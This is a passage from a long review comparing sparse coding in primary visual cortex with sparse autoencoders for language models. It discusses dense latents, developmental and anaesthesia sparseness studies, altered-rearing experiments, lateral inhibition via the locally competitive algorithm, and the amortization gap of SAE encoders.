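Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Dense latents loosely resemble the less sparse neurons in V1 and V4, whose firing moves above and below a background rate. Both seem to track something that always has a value, rather than a feature that is either present or absent.

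Sun and colleagues identified some of these quantities. In early layers, some latents tracked how far the token was from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Near the output, 21 dense latents promoted or suppressed next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These were a fifth of the dense latents in that layer, which implies about 100 in total. Those 100 would account for at least 10 of the active latents on an average token. Another latent affected the certainty of the model's next-token prediction. Removing its direction changed that certainty far more than removing the directions of randomly chosen latents did.

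The title slightly overstates the evidence. The retraining experiment shows that dense latents come from something in the activations, but the team explained fewer than half of them and suspect that some are noisy blends of sparse features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results make such blends plausible. Still, at least some of what a language model represents appears to be dense, and a method that penalizes activity will represent it awkwardly or tend to remove it.

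### What the latents leave out

Dense information can also end up in the residual error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If an SAE explains 85 percent of the variance, the error vector is still about 39 percent as long as the activation, measured from its average. The sparse description applies only to the part that the latents rebuild. The rest could consist of rare features for which the dictionary has no room, many weak features, or structure that is not a sum of directions. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found signs that some of the error is nonlinear, in which case a larger dictionary might not remove it.

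The error resembles the weak responses that calcium imaging misses, but researchers can measure it and add it back into the model. Its size doesn't reliably show whether the latents are right. In the artificial data, when L0 was too low, the correct dictionary left a larger error than one that mixed features, so an SAE may have a smaller error because it mixes features.

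## Following the code through learning and altered experience

There is no agreed standard for how sparse V1 should be, so a change in sparseness is a better test than a single value, provided that the theory predicts the direction of the change. *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) tested two such predictions. If V1 learns a sparse code from visual experience, its activity should become sparser as a young animal grows up. If V1 neurons keep the code sparse by competing with one another, activity should be sparser in an awake animal than under anaesthesia, which disrupts the connections through which they compete. Instead, the recordings showed that activity became less sparse with age and was sparser under anaesthesia than in awake animals.

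### Ferrets growing up

Berkes and colleagues first checked that a sparse coding model behaves as predicted. Its 48 units fluctuate among combinations of coefficients that could plausibly account for an image patch, favoring sparse ones, rather than settling on a single best set. As the model trained on small patches of natural images, its population and lifetime sparseness on new patches both rose steadily.

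The team then showed 25 minutes of movie scenes to 15 awake ferrets and recorded from V1 with 16 electrodes per animal. The ferrets ranged in age from eye opening (29 or 30 days) to adulthood (151 days). Sparseness fell with age on all three measures. The rank correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness and −0.75 for population sparseness, both on the Treves-Rolls index, and −0.79 for activity sparseness. The signals on different electrodes also became more interdependent with age (a correlation of 0.73). Berkes and colleagues speculate that V1 increasingly uses context, supplied by connections within V1 and feedback from higher areas, to resolve ambiguities in the image.

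Age and visual experience increase together, so these recordings cannot separate learning from other kinds of growth. Comparing them with recordings from ferrets raised in the dark to the same ages would help.

Each electrode also picked up several neurons at once. Berkes and colleagues acknowledge that this makes activity look less sparse than it is, but argue that it doesn't affect comparisons between ages. That holds only if pooling has the same effect at every age. If electrodes in older animals picked up more cells, sparseness would appear to fall for that reason alone. If neighbouring neurons were more strongly correlated in older animals, sparseness would appear to rise. For example, two neurons that are each active 10 percent of the time produce a pooled signal that is active 20 percent of the time if they never fire together, but only 10 percent if they always do. So it isn't clear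 that pooling explains the trend. Pooling also mixes cell types, which matters because, according to *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, natural scenes may make excitatory neurons fire more sparsely and inhibitory neurons less sparsely.

### Rats under anaesthesia

The prediction about anaesthesia depends on explaining away. When either of two units could account for an input, inhibition between them helps the network settle on one. If the inhibition weakens, both respond. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in their trained model, all three measures of sparseness fell.

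The researchers used isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, to produce a similar disruption in animals. Earlier work suggested that low doses leave the input to the cortex mostly intact but disrupt connections within it and feedback from higher areas. The researchers recorded 39 units in three rats, awake and at four depths of anaesthesia, during a two-minute film of a walk in the woods. All three measures of sparseness rose significantly with the dose. To check that visual signals still reached V1, they also flashed a light 3.75 times a second. Both the response and the background noise weakened under anaesthesia, and the ratio between them did not change significantly.

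Later recordings from mice suggest that this check was too easy. Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues (2023), in *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, recorded from the nerve fibres that carry signals from the eye to the brain. The median background rate was 20 impulses a second in awake mice and 2 under isoflurane. When a light flickered 3.75 times a second, similar shares of cells followed it in awake mice (63 percent) and under isoflurane (69 percent). At 15 flickers a second, the shares were 47 percent in awake mice and 13 percent under isoflurane. If rats are similar, anaesthesia changes the signals V1 receives as well as the connections within V1, and a test with a slowly flashing light would miss much of the change in those signals.

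Lower firing rates can also raise measured sparseness by themselves. Suppose a unit ignores the film and fires at random, with an average of m impulses per time bin. Its mean squared count is m + m², so over many bins its lifetime Treves-Rolls index is

$$S = 1-\frac{m^2}{m+m^2}=\frac{1}{1+m}$$

Berkes and colleagues used 25-millisecond bins for the rats. With bins that size, a unit firing at random 20 times a second would have an index of 0.67, and one firing at random 4 times a second would have an index of 0.91, though neither is selective for anything. Firing rates in the rats' cortex did fall under isoflurane. Berkes and colleagues think a sparseness measure should depend on overall activity, because some arguments for sparse codes concern energy. That is reasonable for the energy argument, but this dependence makes the measure a poor test of whether units compete. Randomly deleting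 impulses from the awake recordings until the rates matched would show how much of the difference in sparseness remains.

Awake animals also vary in how active they are. In *Population code in mouse V1 facilitates read-out of natural scenes*, Froudarakis, Berens and colleagues (2014) showed mice natural movies and scrambled versions with the same mix of coarse and fine detail but without the structure that forms edges. Under anaesthesia, population sparseness was higher for natural movies (0.26, against 0.21 for scrambled ones), while the average firing rate hardly differed. The pattern was similar in awake mice that were running or moving their whiskers, but not in those sitting still. The result in rats may therefore depend on how active the rats were.

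Froudarakis and colleagues' comparison is more favourable to sparse coding, and the previous objection doesn't apply because firing rates were equal. But it complicates the anaesthesia test. If anaesthetised V1 still responds more sparsely to natural scenes, either the competition between neurons survives anaesthesia or this effect doesn't depend on it. The team's simulations support the second possibility, since they reproduced the main results with independent filters whose outputs were divided by the activity of a surrounding pool, without searching for the sparsest explanation of the image.

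### Sparse coding models that become less sparse

*Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013) showed that the ferret result doesn't contradict sparse coding. It used SAILnet, the spiking network described earlier, in which each unit adjusts its threshold to keep its firing rate near a target. In one simulation, the units began with random receptive fields, high thresholds and strong inhibition, so activity was very sparse. The thresholds then dropped, and all three measures of sparseness fell while the network learned oriented receptive fields. Sparseness rose in another simulation that began with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. The two networks ended at similar levels of sparseness, and their receptive fields matched those of 250 macaque cells equally well.

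Zylberberg and DeWeese imitated the ferret electrodes by adding up the activity of eight units at a time. The trends went in the same direction as for single units but were larger. Pooling may therefore have exaggerated the decline in the ferrets without creating it.

Olshausen and Field's original program, with its settings unchanged, could also make activity either more or less sparse during learning, depending on the length of the random basis functions at the start. A short basis function needs a large coefficient to add much to the image, and the penalty discourages large coefficients. In the simplest case, with one unit, the absolute-value penalty and σ = 1, the unit switches on only if the image extends further than λ/(2g) in the direction of its basis function, where g is the basis function's length. Shortening the basis function from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore raises this threshold fivefold.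 When Zylberberg and DeWeese started with short basis functions, the activity became less sparse as the functions grew to an average length of about 0.5. When they started with long ones, the functions shrank to about the same length and the activity became sparser.

### What the hypothesis still rules out

Zylberberg and DeWeese conclude that trends in sparseness are "not very informative" about what a network is optimizing. The ferret data therefore don't contradict sparse coding, but rising sparseness would also have been weak evidence for it.

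Activity can become sparser without any pressure for an efficient code. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex* (Wosniack, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) models the bursts of activity that spread through mouse V1 before the eyes open. In the model, the strength of cortex-wide bursts adapts to recent activity, which helps the connections from the eye form an orderly map. As a side effect, spontaneous activity gradually becomes sparser, although the model has no sparsity penalty and the animal has not yet seen anything.

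The reply to the ferret result would be stronger with evidence about the starting point. In SAILnet, sparseness falls because thresholds and inhibition begin too high. Physiologists could check whether the same is true of V1 at eye opening. Zylberberg and DeWeese chose these conditions to show that a decline was possible, not from measurements of young ferrets. SAILnet also starts with random receptive fields, which poorly describe a ferret at that age. According to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development*, ferret V1 neurons already prefer particular orientations when the eyes open, even in animals that have lived in complete darkness. Experience then sharpens that preference.

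Starting conditions explain the other results less easily. SAILnet learns inhibitory connections that reduce correlations between its units, whereas activity in the ferrets became more interdependent with age. The measure of dependence also tends to rise with firing rates, so this comparison needs the same control as the one in rats. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge the difference between SAILnet and the ferrets, and the challenge from the anaesthesia result.

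So the hypothesis is now compatible with activity becoming either sparser or denser during development. It still predicts that activity in a mature network won't be dense, although there is no agreed threshold for "dense". If competition keeps the code sparse, the hypothesis also predicts that weakening only that competition won't make activity sparser. This second prediction is more useful, but isoflurane can't test it because the drug affects more than competition.

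### Raising animals in altered visual worlds

A researcher can get a model to match normal adult receptive fields by trying different ways to preprocess the images. The match also doesn't show that the animal learned its receptive fields, since many could have formed without visual experience. Altered rearing addresses both problems. Experimenters change what a young animal sees, and modellers change the training images in the same way but keep the algorithm fixed. If the model is right, its receptive fields should change as the animal's do.

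In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) did this for six conditions that several laboratories had studied in cats. They trained three models on pairs of image patches, one patch for each eye. The models were ICA, K-means and a "product of experts", a probabilistic model whose units favour sparse responses. The table compares the cats with the product-of-experts model. After normal training, 17 percent of that model's units responded to only one eye.

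| Rearing condition | Main findings in cats | Product-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes see mostly one orientation | More neurons prefer that orientation, and more respond to both eyes | Same changes |
| One eye sees horizontal, the other vertical | More neurons respond to one eye, usually preferring the orientation it saw | Same changes, but weaker: 31 percent respond to one eye |
| One eye covered | Almost no responses to the covered eye | No unit responds more strongly to the covered eye |
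| Eyes covered in turn | Between 55 and 91 percent respond to one eye in different experiments | 89 percent respond to one eye |
| One eye covered part of the time | Responses to that eye recover, but few neurons combine the eyes | Substantial recovery with 10 percent binocular images |
| Misaligned eyes | About 80 percent respond to one eye | Only 2 percent respond about equally to both |

This is better evidence than the resemblance between learned filters and normal simple cells, because the same algorithm follows several changes in its input. The test is imperfect, however. Hunt and colleagues mixed 10 percent normal images into the training data for the two conditions with restricted orientations. Without them, most units lost their orientation preferences, and earlier modelling by Hsu and Dayan had found that 10 percent gave a better match with experiments. Hunt and colleagues suggest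 that the normal images might stand in for structure that V1 has before the eyes open, but nobody had established that. The test is also weaker because the cat results were already known.

All three models matched the cats about equally well. Hunt and colleagues take this to mean that the shared principle of sparsity matters more than the details of any algorithm. But many of the changes seem to follow from which inputs occur together. If the two eyes never see the same part of a scene, no pattern that spans both eyes recurs, so almost any method that learns recurring patterns will produce units that respond to only one eye. Different algorithms also behaved alike in Saxe and colleagues' rearing simulations. The models differed most clearly in the simulations of partial covering of one eye, where responses to that eye recovered much less in ICA than in the other two. ICA had half as many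 units as the other models, which may explain the difference better than its learning principle does.

Hunt and colleagues proposed an experiment that would better distinguish between theories. Animals would grow up viewing noise in which most pixels are close to average and a few are very bright or dark, with no relation between neighbouring pixels. When half of the product-of-experts model's training images were of this kind and the rest were natural, it learned receptive fields concentrated on a few pixels, and very few had an orientation preference. Noise with a bell-curve distribution had a much smaller effect. A learning rule that depends only on correlations between pairs of pixels could not tell the two kinds of noise apart, because neither contains such correlations. The prediction for animals was untested when they published it, and even if confirmed, it would support a whole family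 of rules sensitive to sparse structure rather than any one of them.

In an earlier experiment with a related stimulus, *Development of cortical orientation selectivity in the absence of visual experience* (Ohshiro, Hussain and Weliky, 2011) found that orientation selectivity matured in animals that had never seen contours. Ohshiro and colleagues regard this as inconsistent with models that need lines and contours to learn from, and propose a correlation-based rule instead. Hunt and colleagues note that the animals saw spots much sparser than natural scenes, and that their own models predict such spots should have much less influence than noise about as sparse as natural scenes. That may be right, but it means their prediction depends on the noise's sparseness being within a certain range.

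### A prediction made before the recordings

The goggle-rearing results are more impressive because the prediction came first. In 2007, Hsu and Dayan trained a sparse coding model on images dominated by one orientation. They predicted that neurons preferring that orientation would become more sharply tuned than normal and the others more broadly tuned.

Sasaki, Kimura and colleagues (2015), in *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, tested this with three kittens that wore goggles from about three weeks of age. The lenses blurred everything except nearly vertical structure. Neurons preferring vertical responded to a range of orientations 27.6 degrees wide on average, compared with 52.6 degrees for the other neurons in the goggled cats and 40.5 degrees in normal cats. The neurons preferring vertical also had longer receptive fields relative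 to their width, which probably explains at least part of the sharper tuning.

One of the model's predictions was that neurons preferring vertical would differ from the others in the fineness of the stripes they preferred, but Sasaki and colleagues found no significant difference. An earlier study by Sengpiel and colleagues had found no difference in sharpness between neurons preferring the experienced orientations and those preferring others. Its animals saw stripes for three to five hours a day and spent the rest of the day in the dark, so their experience was less restricted. Sasaki and colleagues point out that the model predicts a different effect when the restriction is milder.

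Sharper tuning should leave fewer neurons responding to any one orientation, as a sparse code requires. However, the team measured tuning one neuron at a time, using gratings in anaesthetised animals. The experiment supports a theory of how receptive fields form, but it did not measure how many neurons are active when a goggled cat looks around.

The age at which an animal has an experience can matter as much as its content. In *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset*, experimenters showed young ferrets irregular moving patterns for several hours. In ferrets with no previous visual experience, V1 neurons became selective for those patterns. Ferrets with one to ten days of visual experience instead developed normal selectivity for the direction of motion. A sparse coding model that applies the same learning rule at every age would not reproduce this shift, so a full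 account needs to specify how learning changes during development as well as the objective it optimizes.

### Following features across training checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a language model during training, called checkpoints, so researchers can study the same network at many stages. The simplest method is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) did this for six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, from step 10 to step 988,240. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with 32 active at a time. Researchers can use these SAEs to compare what the latents respond to at different stages, but not to tell whether the model's activity became sparser, because the number of active latents (L0) was 32 at every checkpoint.

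Separate SAEs also make it hard to tell whether a feature has disappeared. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that large SAEs trained on identical activations, but with different random starting values, shared only 30 percent of their latents in one case. If a latent is missing from the next checkpoint's SAE, the model may therefore still have the feature.

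*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids this matching problem with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that takes activations from several checkpoints and reconstructs all of them from one set of latents. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for every checkpoint, so researchers can see whether it contributes early in training, late or throughout. The paper studied a one-billion-parameter Pythia model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early latents tended to respond to particular tokens. Later ones included some for more abstract grammatical categories, such as nouns derived from verbs, and these continued to develop after the model's accuracy had levelled off. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions usually raised its prediction loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart.

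The shift from tokens to categories fits Heap and colleagues' finding that random networks mostly yield single-token latents, while trained networks also yield abstract ones. The shift is good evidence that training changes what the latents respond to, but it is less useful as a test of sparse coding, because a model that learned grammar in a non-sparse form might also yield more grammatical latents when described with a sparse dictionary.

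*Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the weights that turn a model's final activations into scores for possible next tokens, in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint reconstructed these weights well at the end of training but failed on early checkpoints. Thirty-two SAEs could each reconstruct their own checkpoint but needed far more active latents than a dictionary fitted to all the checkpoints together, though that shared dictionary needs a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. These comparisons suggest that the directions change substantially during training, but they cover only one set of weights, not the activity that a piece of text produces.

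None of these three studies is a direct counterpart of the ferret experiment. A direct counterpart would measure how many latents are needed at each checkpoint to reach the same reconstruction quality. The result would still be hard to interpret. An untrained network can already have fairly sparse activations, and training might make them denser as the model adds information about context, or sparser as it organizes that information into reusable features. Superposition doesn't clearly predict which effect should be larger, so researchers would have to specify the starting state and the expected direction of change beforehand to avoid the problem that Zylberberg and DeWeese exposed.

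### Changing what a language model reads

Rearing experiments change an animal's input and then look for the predicted change in its receptive fields. The equivalent experiment on a language model would change the training text and keep the architecture and training method the same. The three checkpoint studies don't do this, since each follows a model through its original training data. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares models after fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, but it varies the fine-tuning method and not the text. It also examines the fine-tuned models through an SAE trained on the original model. This keeps the latents comparable, but the SAE may have no latent for a feature that fine-tuning created.

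Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were in their toy networks' training data. A similar experiment could train two language models on data that differ in how often two topics appear together, while keeping the total amount of text about each topic the same. If overlap increases the loss more for features that occur together, as in the toy networks, topics that often appear together should have directions closer to right angles than topics that seldom do. A researcher could state the expected change before training either model.

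Such an experiment would need the SAE's training text to stay the same. If researchers removed all Arabic from both the language model's training data and the SAE's, the Arabic latents would disappear, but the SAE could not have learned them whatever the language model represented. If they removed Arabic only from the language model's data, the SAE's latents would show what the model does with text it never learned to predict. Sasaki and colleagues similarly tested the goggled cats with every orientation, including those the cats had hardly ever seen. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that some interpretable Arabic latents might appear anyway, so researchers would have to look for latents that appear only when the language model has learned Arabic.

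## Lateral inhibition and iterative inference

Much of the evidence so far does not distinguish a sparse code from a bank of independent filters. But explaining away requires units to influence one another, so independent filters can't do it. Cortex could do it through lateral inhibition, in which neurons in the same population suppress one another, usually through inhibitory interneurons.

### Why overlapping elements have to compete

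Suppose two dictionary elements, d₁ and d₂, each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8. The input is exactly d₁, so the best description gives d₁ a weight of 1 and d₂ a weight of 0. If each unit only measures how well its own element matches the input, the responses are 1 and 0.8. A reconstruction with those weights has a squared error of 0.64, because it equals the input plus 0.8d₂.

A threshold just above 0.8 would silence the second unit in this case. But it would also silence that unit when d₂ really was present at a strength of 0.5, and it would no longer silence the unit in this case if the contrast doubled, raising the responses to 1.6 and 2.

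A unit that should stay on sometimes responds more weakly than one that should be turned off. Suppose d₁ and d₃ are at right angles, d₂ overlaps each of them by 0.4, and the input is d₁ + 0.2d₃. The three units then match the input by 1, 0.48 and 0.2. The second unit responds more than twice as strongly as the third, although the input contains d₃ and not d₂, so no common threshold can keep the third unit on and turn the second off. Subtracting what the other two units already account for reduces the second unit's response to zero, since 0.48 − 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.

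### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse Coding via Thresholding and Local Competition in Neural Circuits*, described a network that does this subtraction. Their locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, follows from the sparse coding objective. With coefficients that can't be negative and a factor of ½ for convenience, the cost of describing an input x is

$$E=\tfrac12\Big\lVert x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

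Write bᵢ for the match between the input and element i, and Gᵢⱼ for the overlap between elements i and j. The slope of the cost as aᵢ changes is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i}=a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}a_j-b_i+\lambda$$

At the minimum, this slope is zero for every active unit. So aᵢ equals bᵢ minus the overlap with other active units, minus λ, or zero if that would be negative. Each unit's best value depends on all the others, so the network has to approach the solution gradually. The LCA gives each unit an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's membrane voltage, which changes according to

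$$\tau\frac{du_i}{dt}=b_i-u_i-\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}a_j \qquad\qquad a_i=\max(0,\;u_i-\lambda)$$

The first term, bᵢ, is the feedforward drive from the image. The second is a leak, which returns the state to zero when there is no input. The sum is the lateral inhibition, through which every active unit suppresses the others in proportion to its own activity and to the overlap between their elements. Units whose elements are at right angles don't affect each other, and units with negative overlap excite each other. As in Brito and Gerstner's single-neuron case, the sparsity penalty λ acts as a threshold. When the states stop changing, the activities satisfy the condition for minimum cost. In *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation* (2011), Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell proved that the network converges to the optimum if that optimum is unique.

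In the two-unit example with λ = 0.1, the first unit ends with a state of 1 and an activity of 0.9. It inhibits the second unit by 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which leaves the second unit with a state of 0.08. That is below the threshold of 0.1, so the second unit is off.

If both states start at zero, both units soon become active. The second reaches an activity of about 0.28 after 1.4 time constants (τ) and doesn't return to zero until about 11 time constants. The more two elements overlap, the longer the network takes to settle on one, so a brain that has to respond quickly might never finish the competition.

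### Wider images and sparser responses

If an image extends beyond a neuron's receptive field, it activates other neurons, and some of these may account for what the first neuron was responding to. Sparse coding therefore predicts that neurons will respond more selectively to the same central patch when the scene around it is visible. Consistent with this, Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, found that showing natural scenes around the receptive field made the responses of V1 neurons sparser in awake monkeys. Zylberberg and colleagues note that stimulating a larger area also reduces the correlations between neurons, as expected if the neurons compete.

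Haider and colleagues (2010) looked for the mechanism by recording from inside V1 neurons in anaesthetized cats. When natural movies extended into the surround, excitatory neurons fired more sparsely and more reliably, and they received more inhibition. One class of inhibitory neurons became more active and less selective. These results are roughly what the LCA would produce if interneurons carried the inhibition.

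In the LCA, a unit that loses the competition has zero output, but its state still depends on the image, so a neuron that loses should still receive input from the image. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* describes cat V1 neurons that fired no impulses for several hundred milliseconds of a natural scene while their membrane voltage followed nearly the same irregular course on every repeat. This result is consistent with the LCA but doesn't favor it over other models, because an independent filter below its threshold would behave the same way.

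The surround experiments change only the image, so they are easier to interpret than the isoflurane result, in which activity became sparser when competition was supposed to be weaker. But they measured how selective individual neurons were, and neurons could become more selective for reasons other than competition.

### Many context effects from one model

A stronger test is whether the LCA reproduces in detail how context changes V1 responses. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, trained a fourfold overcomplete dictionary on natural images and used it in an LCA. They repeated a series of published physiology experiments on 72 of the LCA's units, with the same settings throughout.

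One effect the model reproduced was end-stopping, in which some V1 neurons respond to a short bar but less strongly when the bar extends beyond the receptive field. The feedforward drive to a model unit stops growing once the bar fills its receptive field, but the inhibition keeps growing because units further along the bar, with overlapping fields at the same angle, become active and represent the long bar more efficiently.

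The model also reproduced surround suppression by striped patches, orientation tuning that stays equally sharp as contrast rises, and cross-orientation suppression, in which adding stripes at right angles weakens the response to a neuron's preferred stripes. As in cats, most units showed little surround suppression and a minority showed a lot. The sizes of the effects matched less well:

| Effect | V1 | Model |
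|---|---|---|
| Growth in preferred stimulus size at low contrast (mean ratio) | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Response with the most favourable surround, relative to the centre alone, high contrast | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| The same, low contrast | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Response with added stripes at right angles, relative to preferred stripes alone, high contrast | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| The same, low contrast | 0.11 | 0.59 |

Every effect in the model goes in the right direction but is weaker than in real neurons. Zhu and Rozell attribute part of this difference to the fact that real neurons' responses level off at high contrast, while the model's do not. That is plausible, but nobody chose the model to produce any of these effects, so getting their directions right is still a considerable success.

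More awkwardly, the model fits best when it hasn't finished computing the sparse code. Each frame of a moving stimulus lasted about a thirtieth of a second, or at most about three of the network's time constants. When Zhu and Rozell let the network settle fully, the surround completely suppressed an unrealistically large share of units. They conclude that the sparse coding objective is enough to produce the effects, but that the network's slow dynamics are needed to produce the variety seen in V1. The data therefore support this kind of competition more than the claim that V1 reaches an optimal sparse code. Zhu and Rozell could also match some conflicting physiological reports by changing the model's settings, which makes the theory a bit harder to refute.

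The model also has a limited spatial range. *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* points out that its units interact directly only if their receptive fields overlap, while most surround experiments use stimuli that extend far beyond the recorded neuron's field. Direct interactions can therefore explain only the part of the effect that comes from nearby. Zhu and Rozell mention that indirect effects might reach further, if one unit inhibits a second and so releases a third from inhibition, but their image patches were too small to test this.

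### What divisive normalization also predicts

Divisive normalization is an older and simpler account of many of the same effects. Each neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of a pool of neurons, for example

$$r_i=\frac{b_i^2}{\sigma^2+\sum_j b_j^2}$$

where σ prevents division by a very small number. A larger image or a second set of stripes increases the pool's activity, and every response falls. This predicts surround suppression and cross-orientation suppression without any search for the best explanation. With a suitable pool, it also predicts more selective responses to wider images.

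The theories differ in which neurons they predict will be silent. With σ = 0.5, normalization turns the matches of 1 and 0.8 from the two-unit example into about 0.53 and 0.34, so both units stay active. If all neurons share one pool, normalization also can't change the order of their responses. In the three-unit example, it leaves the second unit more active than the third, while the LCA turns the second off and keeps the third on. An experimenter could look for such reversals in V1 by showing two overlapping patterns of different strengths, though this would require knowing the neurons' receptive fields accurately.

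Normalization models can also give each neuron its own weighted pool, which makes them more selective and harder to distinguish from sparse coding. Zhu and Rozell argue that normalization had not reproduced the variety of effects across a population and could not, without an added sparsity constraint, explain how simple cells get their receptive fields. They acknowledge that a predictive coding model called PC/BC is a closer rival. Its units also compete to account for the input, but by division, and their activity is also sparse. The model reproduces nearly all of the same effects. So the context effects are good evidence that V1 neurons interact in a structured way, but they don't show that the purpose of the interaction is sparsity.

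### Stimulating one neuron at a time

The LCA predicts that when an experimenter forces a single neuron to fire, the neurons most similar to it will be suppressed most. In the model, if one unit's activity rises by 0.1, its inhibition of an active neighbour rises by 0.08 when their elements overlap by 0.8, by 0.02 when they overlap by 0.2, and not at all when they are at right angles. Normalization by a pool that ignores tuning instead predicts similar suppression for all neighbours.

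Chettih and Harvey (2019), in *Single-neuron perturbations reveal feature-specific competition in V1*, tested this in awake mice viewing visual stimuli. They used light to trigger impulses in one neuron in the upper layers of V1 and tracked its neighbours' activity with calcium imaging. On average, stimulating an excitatory neuron suppressed other neurons, with a stronger effect on similarly tuned neurons than on dissimilar ones. The population's response to the stimulated neuron's preferred stimulus fell by about 2 percent.

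This is probably the best evidence for explaining away in V1, because the experimenters changed the activity of one neuron without changing the image. The result rules out an untuned pool as the whole explanation, but not a pool weighted by similarity. A 2 percent effect from one neuron among thousands is not obviously small, but it doesn't show how strongly neurons compete when an image activates many of them together.

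### Excitatory connections between similar neurons

The wiring of V1 initially seems to contradict this result. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* explains that similarly tuned excitatory neurons in the upper layers tend to have more and stronger excitatory connections with each other. In an LCA, similar units inhibit each other, so the direct connections between similar neurons in V1 have the opposite sign from those in an LCA.

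However, the total effect also includes paths through inhibitory neurons. An excitatory neuron can excite an interneuron, which inhibits similarly tuned excitatory neurons. In *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, Sadeh and Clopath (2020) simulated networks with different wiring and found that strong inhibition alone could not explain Chettih and Harvey's result. The connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons also had to be strong and specific to tuning. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies* shows that a network can learn this kind of wiring, after which stimulating one model neuron suppresses similarly tuned ones. In *Biologically realistic excitatory and inhibitory cell properties*, Zhu and Rozell (2012) also obtained realistic inhibitory neurons from a sparse coding network, so an LCA doesn't need excitatory neurons that inhibit each other directly.

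*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues, 2025) found such a pathway in awake mice. The researchers stimulated more than 1,000 groups of excitatory neurons, each group sharing a preferred orientation, while the mice viewed a grey screen. This activated somatostatin (SST) interneurons, especially those with the same preferred orientation. Stimulating about ten similarly tuned SST neurons instead suppressed excitatory neurons with that preference most strongly. Parvalbumin neurons, another major inhibitory type, showed no such dependence on tuning.

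The effect depended strongly on how many neurons were stimulated. Ogando and colleagues trained a decoder to identify orientations from responses to real gratings, then applied it to the activity of the unstimulated neurons. Stimulating one or two neurons made the decoder less likely to output the stimulated neurons' preferred orientation, while stimulating 10 to 100 made it more likely. An LCA can't reproduce this switch, since each additional active unit with an overlapping element only adds to the inhibition of its neighbours. The team reproduced it in a model where inhibition dominates when few neurons are active and excitation catches up as the number grows.

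Stimulating a group of neurons suppressed neighbouring excitatory neurons on average, whatever the group's size. Large groups favoured their own orientation by suppressing neurons with the orthogonal preference more. With one or two stimulated neurons, the average responses of similar and orthogonal neurons hardly differed, and the effect appeared only in the response pattern that the decoder used. Even with these caveats, a simple LCA describes V1 only when few similar neurons are active, if at all. Whether that number stays low enough when an animal views a natural scene is an open question.

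Similar orientation preference is also only a rough substitute for receptive field overlap. Two neurons that prefer vertical edges in different places may have receptive fields that don't overlap, yet a large grating activates both. A long contour also activates both, so exciting each other might be useful. Excitatory connections between such pairs would not contradict competition between neurons whose receptive fields overlap. A better test would compare each connection with the measured overlap between the two neurons' receptive fields.

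Ogando and colleagues also stimulated SST neurons while mice viewed gratings. When the SST neurons preferred the orientation on the screen, the decoder's error fell by about 27 percent (p = 0.04), and the population gave less support to orientations 45 degrees away. They interpret this as explaining away. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but the alternative orientation was never on the screen, so any mechanism that sharpened the response would also have reduced the error. Showing two gratings at once would be more informative, because explaining away should keep the neurons for both orientations active and suppress those tuned to orientations in between.

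A later section describes an experiment in flies that blocked inhibition and measured what happened to the animals' behaviour.

### The single pass of a sparse autoencoder

The encoder of a standard SAE calculates all its latents in one pass. No latent's value depends on another's, so the latents can't compete as the units of an LCA do. But the encoder's weights can reproduce some of the effect of competition. In the two-element example, the encoder could use the direction (d₂ − 0.8d₁)/0.36 for the second latent. That latent's response is then correctly 0 when the input is d₁ and 1 when the input is d₂.

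This solution doesn't extend to a dictionary with more features than dimensions. O'Neill and Klindt proved this for a ReLU encoder in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They call the difference between the encoder's code and the best possible sparse code the amortization gap, because the encoder learns one fixed rule, which spreads the computation for the search over all inputs.

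For the proof, suppose there are N features in M dimensions, with M less than N, and any two features can occur together. Suppose also that the encoder recovers every feature's strength exactly.

1. Present each feature alone. Before the ReLU, its own latent must have exactly the right value, and every other latent must be zero or negative.
2. Present features i and j together. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so each latent's value is the sum of its values for i alone and j alone. Latent i already had the right value for i alone, so feature j must add exactly zero to it.
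3. The same applies to every pair. A table of every latent's response to every feature would therefore have nonzero values on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which means that its rank is N.
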